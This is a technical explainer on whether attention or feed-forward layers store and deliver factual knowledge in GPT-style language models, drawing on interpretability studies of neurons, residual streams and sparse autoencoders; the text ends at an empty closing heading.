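# Attention and feed-forward layers as sources of knowledge in GPT-style language models

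## The Transformer of 2017, GPT, and the residual stream

A GPT-style language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a sentence, a program picks a word according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Most current models of this kind use some version of the Transformer, a design that a group of mostly Google researchers published in 2017. A Transformer is a stack of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer updates the vector that represents each word, using the vectors of the words before it. The feed-forward sublayer (hereafter the feed-forward layer) is a small two-step network that transforms each word's vector separately.

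Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a well-trained model assigns a high probability to "Paris". The prompt does not contain that word, so the link between France and Paris must come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training and fixed afterward. Researchers call knowledge that comes from the weights parametric knowledge, to distinguish it from information in the prompt. If the prompt had begun with "In this novel the French have moved their capital to Lyon", a model could copy "Lyon" from the prompt without needing any information about Lyon in its weights.

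Researchers have tried to find which of the two sublayers supplies parametric knowledge, and at what depth, by reading weights, interfering with models while they run, editing them, and training models with parts changed or missing. Their answers differ. Some of the difference is real disagreement about how models work, and some arises because "supplies" can mean several relations that can hold separately. Distinguishing these relations requires some detail about how the Transformer works.

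### Tokens, embeddings and the training objective

The network works on tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They built its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. Vocabularies have since grown. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes Meta's family of open models, reports 128,000 tokens, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 201,088. People in the field often say "word" when they mean "token".

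An embedding table turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the model (768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 3 8B). The early GPT models also add a learned vector for each position in the text, because attention alone does not account for word order. More recent models encode position inside the attention calculation.

Training adjusts the embedding table and all the other weights together. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, published in 2018, trained the first GPT to maximise

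L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

where the u's are the tokens of the training text and k is the number of earlier tokens that the model can use. Each token serves as the right answer for the tokens before it. The objective contains no separate term for facts and does not assign them to any particular weights. Any weight that makes "Paris" likelier after "The capital of France is" lowers the error on sentences of that sort, wherever in the network it sits. The builders of GPT-2 even removed Wikipedia from the training text, so that model had to pick up its capitals from other web pages.

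### The design of 2017

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built the Transformer for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), so it has two stacks of layers. An encoder of six layers processes the source sentence, and a decoder of six layers produces the translation one token at a time. Every token position carries a vector of width 512 from the bottom of its stack to the top. Each encoder layer has two sublayers, self-attention followed by a feed-forward layer. Each decoder layer has a third sublayer between these two, cross-attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's output.

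Each sublayer has the same wrapper around it:

output = LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

The "x +" is the residual connection, which adds the sublayer's output to the incoming vector instead of replacing the vector. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift, which keeps training stable.

For attention, the formula is

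Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

"Attention Is All You Need" packs all positions into matrices, but the computation is easier to follow for one position i and one attention head, of which several run in parallel in the sublayer. The head multiplies the vector xᵢ by a weight matrix W_Q to get a query. It multiplies the vector xⱼ at each position j that it may draw on by two more matrices, W_K and W_V, to get a key and a value. The dot product of the query with a key gives a score for how well the two match. The head divides each score by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of the key (64 in this design, so the divisor is 8). Vaswani and colleagues added this scaling because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish, and the dot product has variance dₖ if the entries of query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The softmax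 exponentiates the scaled scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights aᵢⱼ that add up to one. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights.

The base model has eight heads of 64 dimensions each, and 8 × 64 makes up the full width of 512. In the original description the model strings the eight results together and multiplies them by an output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that one can cut that matrix into a block W_O for each head and get the same result by letting every head add its own contribution. What one head adds at position i is then

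Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O

In this expression, the weights aᵢⱼ determine which positions the information comes from. Separately, the product W_V W_O determines what the head takes from those positions and in what form it arrives. Elhage and colleagues fairly describe moving information as the fundamental action of a head, but W_V W_O is a matrix of trained weights and need not simply copy. A head could in principle take in a vector that represents France and output one that represents Paris.

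The feed-forward layer computes

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the 2017 model W₁ has 2,048 columns, four times the width of the vector. Each column yields one number, which is large when x points in a similar direction to the column. The max sets negative numbers to zero. The numbers that survive are the activations of the layer's 2,048 neurons, and each of them scales one row of W₂. The layer's output is the sum of the scaled rows. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, leave out the bias terms b, as many recent models do, and write the layer as a sum over neurons. In slightly simplified notation:

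FFN(x) = Σᵤ nᵤ vᵤ, with nᵤ = max(0, x · kᵤ)

Here kᵤ denotes the input weights of neuron u, called its feed-forward key, and vᵤ denotes its output weights, called its feed-forward value. The names come from viewing the layer as a memory that matches patterns and returns stored content.

In this form, the two sublayers look similar, since both score a set of keys and add up values in proportion to the scores. But attention computes its keys and values from the prompt, whereas a feed-forward layer's keys and values are weights that stay the same for every prompt. Attention also has fixed weights, including W_V and W_O, so this difference alone doesn't establish that feed-forward layers hold what the model has learned while attention handles what the prompt provides.

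### From translation to GPT

The first GPT had no source sentence to translate, so Radford and colleagues dropped the encoder and, with it, cross-attention. Their model was a stack of twelve decoder layers of width 768, each with twelve attention heads and 3,072 feed-forward neurons. They replaced ReLU's sharp cut-off at zero with GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape.

GPT models kept the decoder's causal mask. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that its weight becomes zero. The vector at position i therefore depends only on the tokens up to that point and cannot take in token i + 1, which the model has to predict from it. This lets the model learn from a prediction at every position of a training text at once.

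GPT-2 brought a change that looks minor and matters a good deal here. Its designers moved normalisation from after the residual addition to the input of each sublayer, and added one more normalisation at the end of the stack. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the resulting layer for two more recent families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3:

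a = Attention(Norm(h))

h′ = h + a

m = FFN(Norm(h′))

next h = h′ + m

The GPT-2 arrangement is usually chosen because it makes training more stable. *NormFormer* (2021) confirms this benefit but also reports a side effect, larger gradients in early layers than in late ones. The arrangement also makes it easier to trace where a prediction comes from, because sublayers only add to the running total h as it passes up the stack, whereas in the 2017 design normalisation rescales the total after every addition.

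Later models changed the inside of both sublayers. Many now use a gated feed-forward layer called SwiGLU, which *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) sets out for a Llama-style model. In the notation used above, the layer is

FFN(x) = (SiLU(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up) W_down

where SiLU is another smooth curve and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The activation of a neuron is now a product of two matches instead of a single one. Each neuron still scales one fixed output vector, a row of W_down, so the sum over neurons survives the change.

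Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one set of keys and values, which speeds up text generation and reduces the memory needed to store keys and values during generation. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads.

A mixture of experts splits the feed-forward layer into many separate networks, called experts. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI describes as building on the architectures of GPT-2 and GPT-3, each layer has 128 experts. A small linear map, the router, scores them for each token. The four with the highest scores run, and the model adds their outputs, weighted by a softmax over those four scores. The feed-forward weights that can affect a prediction therefore vary from token to token. The model's attention layers alternate between attending to all earlier tokens and only the most recent 128, so half of them cannot fetch information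 from far back in a document.

### The residual stream

Elhage and colleagues gave the running total its usual name, the residual stream, and defined it as the original embedding plus the outputs of all previous layers. At the last position of a prompt, after L layers, it equals

h = x + Σₗ aₗ + Σₗ mₗ

where x is the embedding of the last token (with its position vector, in models that have one), aₗ is what the attention sublayer of layer l added at that position and mₗ is what the feed-forward layer added. For the smallest GPT-2, with twelve layers, that makes 25 vectors. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and so 65 vectors. If one splits attention into its heads, GPT-2's 25 become 157.

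To turn h into a prediction, the model multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σᵥ exp(z_v)

The first GPT reuses the embedding table, transposed, as its unembedding. Llama 3.1 8B has a separate matrix for each job. Because multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logits as a sum as well:

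z = xU + Σₗ aₗU + Σₗ mₗU

Each sublayer therefore contributes its own list of scores, one per token, and these lists add up to the final scores. Multiplying an internal vector by U to see which tokens' scores it raises or lowers is called vocabulary projection. One can apply it to any vector of width d, including a single head's output or a single feed-forward value.

Suppose, for example, that the attention sublayers together raise the logit of "Paris" by 3 relative to that of "Lyon", and the feed-forward layers raise it by another 2. The gap is then 5, and the odds of "Paris" against "Lyon" are e⁵, about 148 to 1. Removing the feed-forward contribution from the sum would lower the odds to e³, about 20 to 1. A contribution that raises every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, because the softmax cancels it, so "this layer promotes Paris" is meaningful only in comparison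 with other words.

The decomposition is arithmetically exact, but GPT-2 and its successors normalise h before the unembedding, and the divisor depends on the whole sum. Analysts commonly fix the divisor at its value from the actual run, which restores additivity, though removing a term from the model would change the divisor. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, regard normalisation layers as an obstacle to this kind of analysis and have removed them from GPT-2 models up to the largest, GPT-2 XL.

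Reading the terms as separate causes is riskier. A small case from Ferrando and colleagues shows why. Take two layers that each contain one simplified head, which just multiplies the stream by a matrix, W₁ in the lower layer and W₂ in the upper. Written out in full, the logits are

xU + xW₁U + xW₂U + xW₁W₂U

The last term passes through both heads. In the residual sum, it counts as part of the upper head's output because that head added it, but it would not exist without W₁. Real models have dozens of layers and many such paths, and a feed-forward layer near the top may be transforming the combined output of twenty earlier sublayers.

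Terms can also cancel. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. They found hints of such removal in neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so that the neurons subtract what they detect. Csordás and colleagues measured something similar for whole sublayers in Llama 3.1 70B. After a few early layers, sublayers in the first half of the network tend to add vectors that partly oppose the stream, while those after about the middle tend to reinforce it. The additions also shrink relative to the stream at about the same depth, most sharply for attention, and grow again in the last few layers. They measured this on ten mathematics problems, so the pattern may differ on factual sentences. The size of an addition also can't be used to tell which words it favours.

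The term xU belongs to neither sublayer. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which. The corresponding term in full-sized models, xU, often helps with pairs like "Barack" and "Obama", so a little next-word knowledge sits in the embedding and unembedding tables. This knowledge helps little with "The capital of France is", because the last token is "is".

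### What crosses from one position to another

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calls the comparison of queries with keys "the only all-to-all comparison of tokens in the entire transformer". Feed-forward layers, normalisation and the unembedding all work on one position at a time. Vaswani and colleagues specify that the feed-forward network acts on each position "separately and identically". Every GPT since has done the same, except that in mixture-of-experts models the router may choose different experts at different positions.

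If we removed the attention sublayers from a GPT and kept all the feed-forward layers, however large, the vector above "is" would depend only on the token "is" and its position. The model would therefore have to make the same prediction after "The capital of France is" as after "The price of bread is". Storing more facts would not help, because the word needed to select the right fact is one token back, and information from it could not reach the position where the model makes the prediction.

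So attention is necessary for almost any factual completion, and we can know this from the architecture without running an experiment. But we can't tell from the architecture alone whether attention carries only the subject's identity, a partly processed description of the subject, or the finished answer.

### Where the weights are

In a standard GPT layer, the feed-forward sublayer has twice as many weights as the attention sublayer, according to the count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Attention has four d × d matrices, for queries, keys, values and output, which makes 4d² weights. The feed-forward sublayer has two matrices of size d × 4d, which makes 8d². In the smallest GPT-2, where d = 768, each layer has about 2.4 million attention weights and 4.7 million feed-forward weights, or roughly 28 and 57 million over all twelve layers.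 The model's embedding table, at 50,257 × 768, holds another 39 million, more than all the attention sublayers together.

The feed-forward layers' share of the weights has since grown further. When query heads share keys and values, the key and value matrices are smaller. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the number of weights for queries, keys and values together as (number of query heads + 2 × number of key-value heads) × d × head width. Llama 3.1 8B has d = 4,096, 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads of width 128, and 14,336 feed-forward neurons, according to the configuration reproduced in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), which agrees with Meta's own figures. In each layer, the query, key and value matrices therefore have (32 + 16) × 4,096 × 128 weights, about 25.2 million, and the output matrix adds 16.8 million. The gated feed-forward layer has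 three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336 weights each, 176.2 million in total.

| Model | Attention weights per layer | Feed-forward weights per layer | Feed-forward share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 2.4 million | 4.7 million | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 million | 176.2 million | 81% |
| gpt-oss-120b, all experts | about 27 million | about 3,190 million | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the four experts in use | about 27 million | about 100 million | 79% |

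The row for all experts comes from OpenAI's totals of 114.71 billion feed-forward and 0.96 billion attention weights, spread over 36 layers. The last row may be more informative. For any single token, gpt-oss-120b uses feed-forward and attention weights in nearly the same proportion as Llama does, but across all tokens it has about thirty times as many feed-forward weights available as it uses for one.

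These proportions show where there is room for facts, but not where the facts are stored. Early tests of the architecture also give little support to the idea that one sublayer matters much more than the other. Vaswani and colleagues tried variants of their translation model and scored them by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The base model scored 25.8. With half as many feed-forward neurons it scored 25.4, and with twice as many 26.2, while a version with one wide attention head instead of eight scored 24.9. Changing the number of neurons also changed the model's total size, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the neurons. Kaplan and colleagues held the number of non-embedding weights fixed and varied the shape of the model, including the ratio of feed-forward neurons to width. The loss changed by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. But the loss is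 an average over every token in ordinary text, and few of those tokens depend on a fact such as the name of a capital, so a model could get noticeably worse at facts without changing the average much.

### "The capital of France is"

Suppose each word of the prompt is one token, so the model starts with five vectors, one per position. Researchers who study factual recall describe a fact as having a subject (France), a relation (capital) and an attribute (Paris). In this prompt the relation comes before the subject, so the causal mask keeps information about France out of the vector above "capital". The vector above "France" can draw on "The capital of", and the vector above "is" can draw on the whole prompt. The model predicts the next word from the vector above "is" at the top of the stack, but that vector contains nothing about France or capitals when it enters the first layer.

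The architecture allows different ways of getting from the one state to the other. In one, attention heads bring the identity of the subject and the relation to the last position, where neurons in a feed-forward layer respond to the combination and add a vector that raises the probability of "Paris". In another, a feed-forward layer at the "France" position adds information associated with France, including Paris, and a head in a later layer copies the Paris part to the "is" position. In a third, no feed-forward layer takes part. A head attends from "is" to "France", and its matrix W_V W_O converts the representation of France into that of Paris. All three can give "Paris" the same probability, and a real model may combine them.

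People could reasonably point to different sublayers as the source of "Paris", and they would mean different things by "source". It is useful to distinguish four senses of the word.

A sublayer stores the fact if its weights hold the association between France and Paris, so that a suitable change to them would change the stored fact. Transport means moving information between positions, which only attention can do. A sublayer makes a direct contribution if the vector it adds at the last position raises the logit of "Paris" relative to other words. Projecting aₗ or mₗ onto the vocabulary measures this contribution. The model has a causal need for a sublayer if "Paris" is no longer the top prediction when someone removes or disrupts the sublayer's output.

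| How the model might recall Paris | Storage | Transport | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward lookup at "is" | feed-forward | attention | feed-forward |
| Feed-forward lookup at "France", then a head moves the result | feed-forward | attention | attention |
| A head converts France to Paris as it moves it | attention | attention | attention |

The middle row is the most likely to mislead. The residual sum for the last position contains only what sublayers added at that position. The output of a feed-forward layer at "France" therefore has no term of its own in the sum, and its effect is included in the term of whichever attention head copied the result to the last position. Someone who measured only direct contributions would attribute to attention a fact stored in feed-forward weights.

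When the prompt itself states the answer, as in the novel where the capital is Lyon, a head can copy "Lyon" forward. This involves transport and a direct contribution, but no weight in the model has to store the fact.

The table has no column for causal need because it depends on more than the route. Every link in a chain is needed to produce the answer, including links that store no facts, such as a sublayer that only marks "France" as the subject of the sentence so that a later head can find it. But if a model recalls Paris along two routes, removing either one may still leave "Paris" as the top prediction by a clear margin. In a test that removes one sublayer at a time, neither route would then appear necessary, even though the weights on both store the fact.

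## Evidence from feed-forward weights: keys that match patterns and values that promote words

Researchers can look for stored knowledge by examining a model's weights. Many began with the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. This method provides evidence only about storage. It can show that a neuron's weights link a kind of text to a kind of word, but not how much the link contributes to a given prediction, or whether the prediction would fail without it.

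As a sum over neurons, without bias terms, a feed-forward layer adds this to the residual stream:

FFN(x) = Σᵤ max(0, x · kᵤ) vᵤ

An attention head, without its scaling factor and output matrix, computes something very similar:

Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(q · kⱼ) vⱼ

The two sums differ mainly in where their keys and values come from (trained weights in the first, the prompt in the second) and in the second sum's use of a softmax. The softmax makes a head's weights add up to one, so a larger weight on one position leaves less for the others. Neuron activations have no such constraint, so a layer can have hundreds of active neurons or, in principle, none.

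Vaswani and colleagues, who invented the Transformer, noticed the resemblance. The third version of their paper, posted in June 2017, has an appendix titled "Two Feed-Forward Layers = Attention over Parameters", which later versions omit. They replaced every feed-forward layer in their translation model with attention over trained keys and values, keeping the number of weights the same. With 8 heads and 1,536 key-value pairs per head, the model scored 25.5 BLEU, compared with 25.8 for the original. With 512 pairs per head, it scored 25.9. (For this second version, the appendix gives 8 heads in its text and 16 in its table, but only 16 keeps the number of weights the same.) The replacement performed about as well as the original layers, though each training step took about 30% longer.

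Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues later moved such trained pairs into the attention sublayer, as Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) describe in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*. These experiments showed that a feed-forward layer has the form of a memory, but not what an ordinary language model stores there.

### What makes a neuron fire

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. The model has width 1,024 and 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled ten neurons from each layer, or 160 of the model's 65,536. They then ran the model on every sentence of its training text, cut off after each word, so "Paris is large" would give the inputs "Paris", "Paris is" and "Paris is large". For each sampled neuron, they kept the 25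 inputs that activated it most strongly.

Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns in each neuron's 25 inputs, with one student assigned to each neuron. A pattern counted if at least three inputs shared it. The students labelled it shallow if it concerned the wording, such as a recurring phrase, and semantic if it concerned the topic. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the inputs fitted at least one pattern.

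Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. One neuron in layer 1, for example, fired on inputs ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 upward. A neuron in layer 13 fired on inputs that broke off inside a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 fired on sentences about television shows that had little wording in common. In a second test, on 1,600 neurons, Geva and colleagues deleted the first, the last or a random word from the inputs that activated each neuron most and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last word generally had the largest effect, but the effect was smaller in the upper layers, which is consistent with the shift from shallow to semantic patterns.

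Geva and colleagues did not repeat the annotation with random directions in place of feed-forward keys as a control. Similar texts tend to have similar vectors inside a model, so the 25 inputs furthest along an arbitrary direction might share patterns too. Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum.

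A feed-forward key is also matched against a single vector, not against the text itself. By layer 16, that vector contains information added by the fifteen earlier layers and by layer 16's own attention sublayer. If a neuron fires at the word "the" because the sentence is about television, attention must have brought that information to "the". *MemoryLLM* (2026) raises a related objection, that there is no straightforward mapping from the keys of a middle layer back to the input words. The semantic patterns in the upper layers therefore depend on both attention and feed-forward weights, and the key performs only the last step of the matching.

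### What a neuron adds when it fires

Geva and colleagues projected each feed-forward value vector onto the vocabulary, which gives every word a score. They then checked whether the top-scoring word was the one that came next in the training text after the input that most activated the corresponding neuron. It almost never was in layers 1 to 10, but the rate of agreement rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%.

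They compare this with 0.0004%, the rate for a word picked at random from a vocabulary of about 270,000. That baseline is too easy to beat, since "the" makes up roughly one word in twenty of English text and a value that always promoted it would agree far more often than that. The individual matches are better evidence. Among the 100 values that put the most probability on a single word, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 agreed with the next word of at least one of their neuron's top 50 inputs. A value in layer 15 that promotes "part" agreed with the next word in 92% of its neuron's top 50 inputs, including a sentence that continued "owing in large part". One in layer 16 that promotes "line" agreed in 84%, including an input about a ship of the line. Others agreed much less often. A value that promotes "jail" agreed in 4%, or two inputs out of 50.

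Agreement on one exact word is a demanding test, and a value might instead favour a group of words. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked for such groups in the same Wikipedia model and in the smallest GPT-2. They expressed the amount a neuron adds to a word's logit as the product of two factors. The first is the dot product of the neuron's feed-forward value with the word's column of the unembedding, which is the same for every prompt. The second is the neuron's activation, which depends on the prompt but is the same for every word.

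This invented example uses three-component vectors and ignores normalisation. The stream at the last position is x = (1, 2, 0), and a neuron has the feed-forward key (0, 1, −1) and the feed-forward value (0.5, 0, 1). The dot product of x with the key is 0 + 2 + 0 = 2, so the neuron's activation is 2 and it adds (1, 0, 2) to the stream, which becomes (2, 2, 2). The vocabulary has three words, with unembedding columns (1, 0, 1) for "Paris", (1, 0.5, 0) for "Lyon" and (−1, 1, 0) for "bread".

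| Word | Logit before | Fixed score of the value | Added (score × 2) | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1.5 | +3 | 4 | 21% | 72% |
| Lyon | 2 | 0.5 | +1 | 3 | 58% | 27% |
| bread | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 21% | 1% |

The neuron raises the scores of both cities and lowers the score of "bread", but it raises "Paris" more than "Lyon", which changes the top prediction. If the activation had been 1 instead of 2, "Paris" and "Lyon" would have tied at 2.5. If the stream's dot product with the key had been negative, the neuron would have added nothing, although its weights would still favour "Paris".

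Annotators looked for groups of at least four related words among the 30 top-scoring words of each feed-forward value. They examined ten values per layer, 160 from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2. One GPT-2 value promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another promotes words for measuring, such as "kg", "percent" and "yards". The annotators could assign 55% of the top words to a group in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2. This time Geva and colleagues compared the results with those for random vectors, which were 23% and 16%. The feed-forward values are clearly more orderly than chance, though the annotators could not assign most of GPT-2's top words to a group.

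The groups also suggest that one value can store a category, such as drinks. To store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a neuron would need a feed-forward key that matches France and capitals together and a value that promotes "Paris" above other cities. Neither of these studies tested for such pairs. Researchers who search for "knowledge neurons" do test for them, mostly by changing activations or weights.

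In 2022, Geva and colleagues also tested whether neurons bring a word to the top by promoting it or by suppressing its rivals. Using 2,000 sentences and a 24-layer GPT-2, they examined cases where a feed-forward layer moved the model's eventual answer into first place and it stayed there. On average, the ten neurons with the largest effect on the residual stream gave that word scores ranging from −4.9 to 8.5, with a mean of 1.3. When a layer pushed a leading word out of first place, the mean score for that word was only 0.1, so it seems to have lost its place mainly because other words rose. In their earlier study, Geva and colleagues had guessed that feed-forward layers might instead veto the leading candidate. The distinction between promotion and suppression is not entirely firm, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output. A score near zero therefore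 amounts to suppression if most other words' scores rise.

### From one neuron to a whole layer

The word a layer promotes most usually results from many neurons combined rather than from any single one. In the Wikipedia model, Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. They then compared the top word of the layer's summed output with the top word of each feed-forward value in the layer. In every layer, the output's top word matched none of the values' top words in at least 68% of cases.

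When a single neuron's top word matched its layer's, the word was a common one such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the input had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may cache very common patterns, while everything else needs many neurons together. If so, a fact such as France's capital, which appears in text far less often than "of the", is more likely to be spread over several neurons than stored in one, in which case listing the words each neuron promotes would miss it.

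### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it fires on unrelated things. Such a neuron adds the same feed-forward value each time, so its key and value cannot both be described simply. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in large language models. The 3.6 patterns per neuron are often cited as an early sign of this, but a neuron's patterns can be related in meaning. The only neuron that Geva and colleagues set out in full, in layer 5, responds to inputs that end in "press" and to inputs about the news media. The first pattern covers both pressing a button and a press conference, and the second overlaps with it.

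Because of polysemantic neurons, many researchers stopped interpreting individual neurons and trained substitutes for them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors as sums of a few entries from a long list. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will have one meaning. A transcoder instead learns to approximate a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using a wider layer in which few units are active at once.

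Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the substitutes are easier to interpret than ordinary neurons in five models. In one automatic test, a language model summarises the texts that activate a feature, then uses the summary to predict which new texts will activate it; a perfect score is 1. In a separate check, one of the researchers looked at the ten texts that most activated each feature, without knowing where the feature came from, and judged whether they had a clear pattern.

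| Source of features (middle layer) | Summary test, Gemma 2 2B | Summary test, Llama 3.1 8B | No clear pattern, out of 50 (Gemma 2 2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.82 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 0.79 | not tested | 23 |
| All feed-forward neurons | 0.71 | 0.75 | 36 |
| Only the ten most active neurons | 0.77 | 0.81 | 32 |
| Untrained, random weights | 0.68 | 0.66 | not tested |

On the summary test, neurons score close to sparse autoencoders, and closer still when only the ten most active neurons count for each token. But untrained weights score 0.68 on Gemma, only slightly below the 0.71 for all its trained neurons, so much of a score on this test doesn't depend on what the model has learned. In other tests, the neurons split simple concepts across several features less often, while the autoencoders were better at separating two properties that tend to occur together, such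 as gender and profession. The human judge found no clear pattern for about 70% of the neurons and about 70% of the autoencoder features. The earlier study found a pattern for every neuron, but it used different models and layers, and its standard was lower because three similar inputs out of 25 were enough to count as a pattern. The 2025 comparison is good evidence that sparse autoencoders have little advantage over neurons, and weaker evidence that either is easy to interpret.

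Transcoders did better with the human judge, but some of their features may duplicate neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 published transcoders and found many features whose input and output weights closely match those of a single neuron. Such features make up a small part of most transcoders, but they fire so often that they account for around half or more of all feature activations in late layers. Ye and colleagues had matched only 3% of a transcoder's features to neurons, but they used a much stricter standard for a match and did not weight features by how often they fired.

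Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that neurons are easier to interpret when they fire strongly. At their highest activations, neurons in Gemma 3 4B were about as consistent in meaning as transcoder features. Over the whole range of activations, they were clearly less consistent than those features, and their weaker activations fell into several clusters. Geva and colleagues looked only at the inputs that activated each neuron most, where neurons are easiest to interpret.

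Their results on word pairs bear more directly on specific knowledge. They picked 1,500 two-word phrases and searched for the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each one. The input that most strongly activated the transcoder feature contained the right phrase 76% of the time, while the neuron's strongest input almost never did. Neurons as a group still carried the information, since their activations separated texts with the phrase from texts without it very well. A fact about one country is similarly narrow, so a search for a neuron dedicated to it may well fail even if the feed-forward weights store the fact.

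Newer models use gated feed-forward layers, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two matches and can be negative. When it is negative, the layer subtracts the neuron's feed-forward value. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that a strongly active neuron behaves approximately as if it had two feed-forward keys. The key for positive activations is the sum of the neuron's two input vectors, and the key for negative activations is their difference. They therefore treat each neuron as two features, one that promotes a set of words and another that suppresses the same set.

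### Early layers, and neurons in use

In the lower layers of the Wikipedia model, the feed-forward values almost never agreed with the next word. Geva and colleagues suggest that lower layers may represent words differently from the unembedding, which would make vocabulary projection the wrong tool there. But the 2022 study found groups of related words in the values of every layer, so the early values are at least partly readable. Part of the explanation may be that an early value does not need to promote any word, because it can add something that later layers use. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an example in Pythia-1B, a small open model, where 18 neurons and one attention head do most of the matching of verbs to subjects. Some of the neurons fire on plural subjects, marking a word like "dogs" as plural without favouring any next word. Others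 promote the matching verb form or, oddly, oppose it.

The evidence so far is correlational. A feed-forward key may match a pattern and its value may promote a suitable word while other parts of the model determine the prediction. Testing whether a neuron matters requires changing its activation. In 2022, Geva and colleagues did this in GPT-2 by picking ten feed-forward values that promote words like "safe" and "thank" and holding their neurons at a high activation. On prompts that tend to produce abusive text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting text in general. This confirms that the values affect words in the expected direction, but it doesn't show that the model normally relies on those ten neurons.

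Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, started instead from neurons that Llama 3.1 8B does use. They gave the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and estimated each neuron's influence on the answer. One influential neuron, in layer 23, fires on the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. Changing this neuron's activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron works for other states too, so it cannot be where the model stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. It seems to steer the model toward naming a capital, and other weights must supply which one.

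Conversely, a neuron can take part in a behaviour that continues without it. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Switching off all six changed the probability of the model's first choice by 42 percentage points on average. When they had already switched off nearly every other neuron in the same six layers, removing any one of the six made almost no difference.

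They searched for such groups across ten million prompts. On 10.3% of new prompts, they found a group that accounted for at least one layer's contribution, against 3% for a random baseline. Of the groups they classified, 42% dealt with common phrases and under 4% with retrieval or calculation. The figure for retrieval may be too low, because they examined neurons only at the last position of each prompt. If a feed-forward layer retrieves "Paris" at the word "France" and attention then moves the result to the last position, their method would miss the retrieval.

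### How much the word "memory" explains

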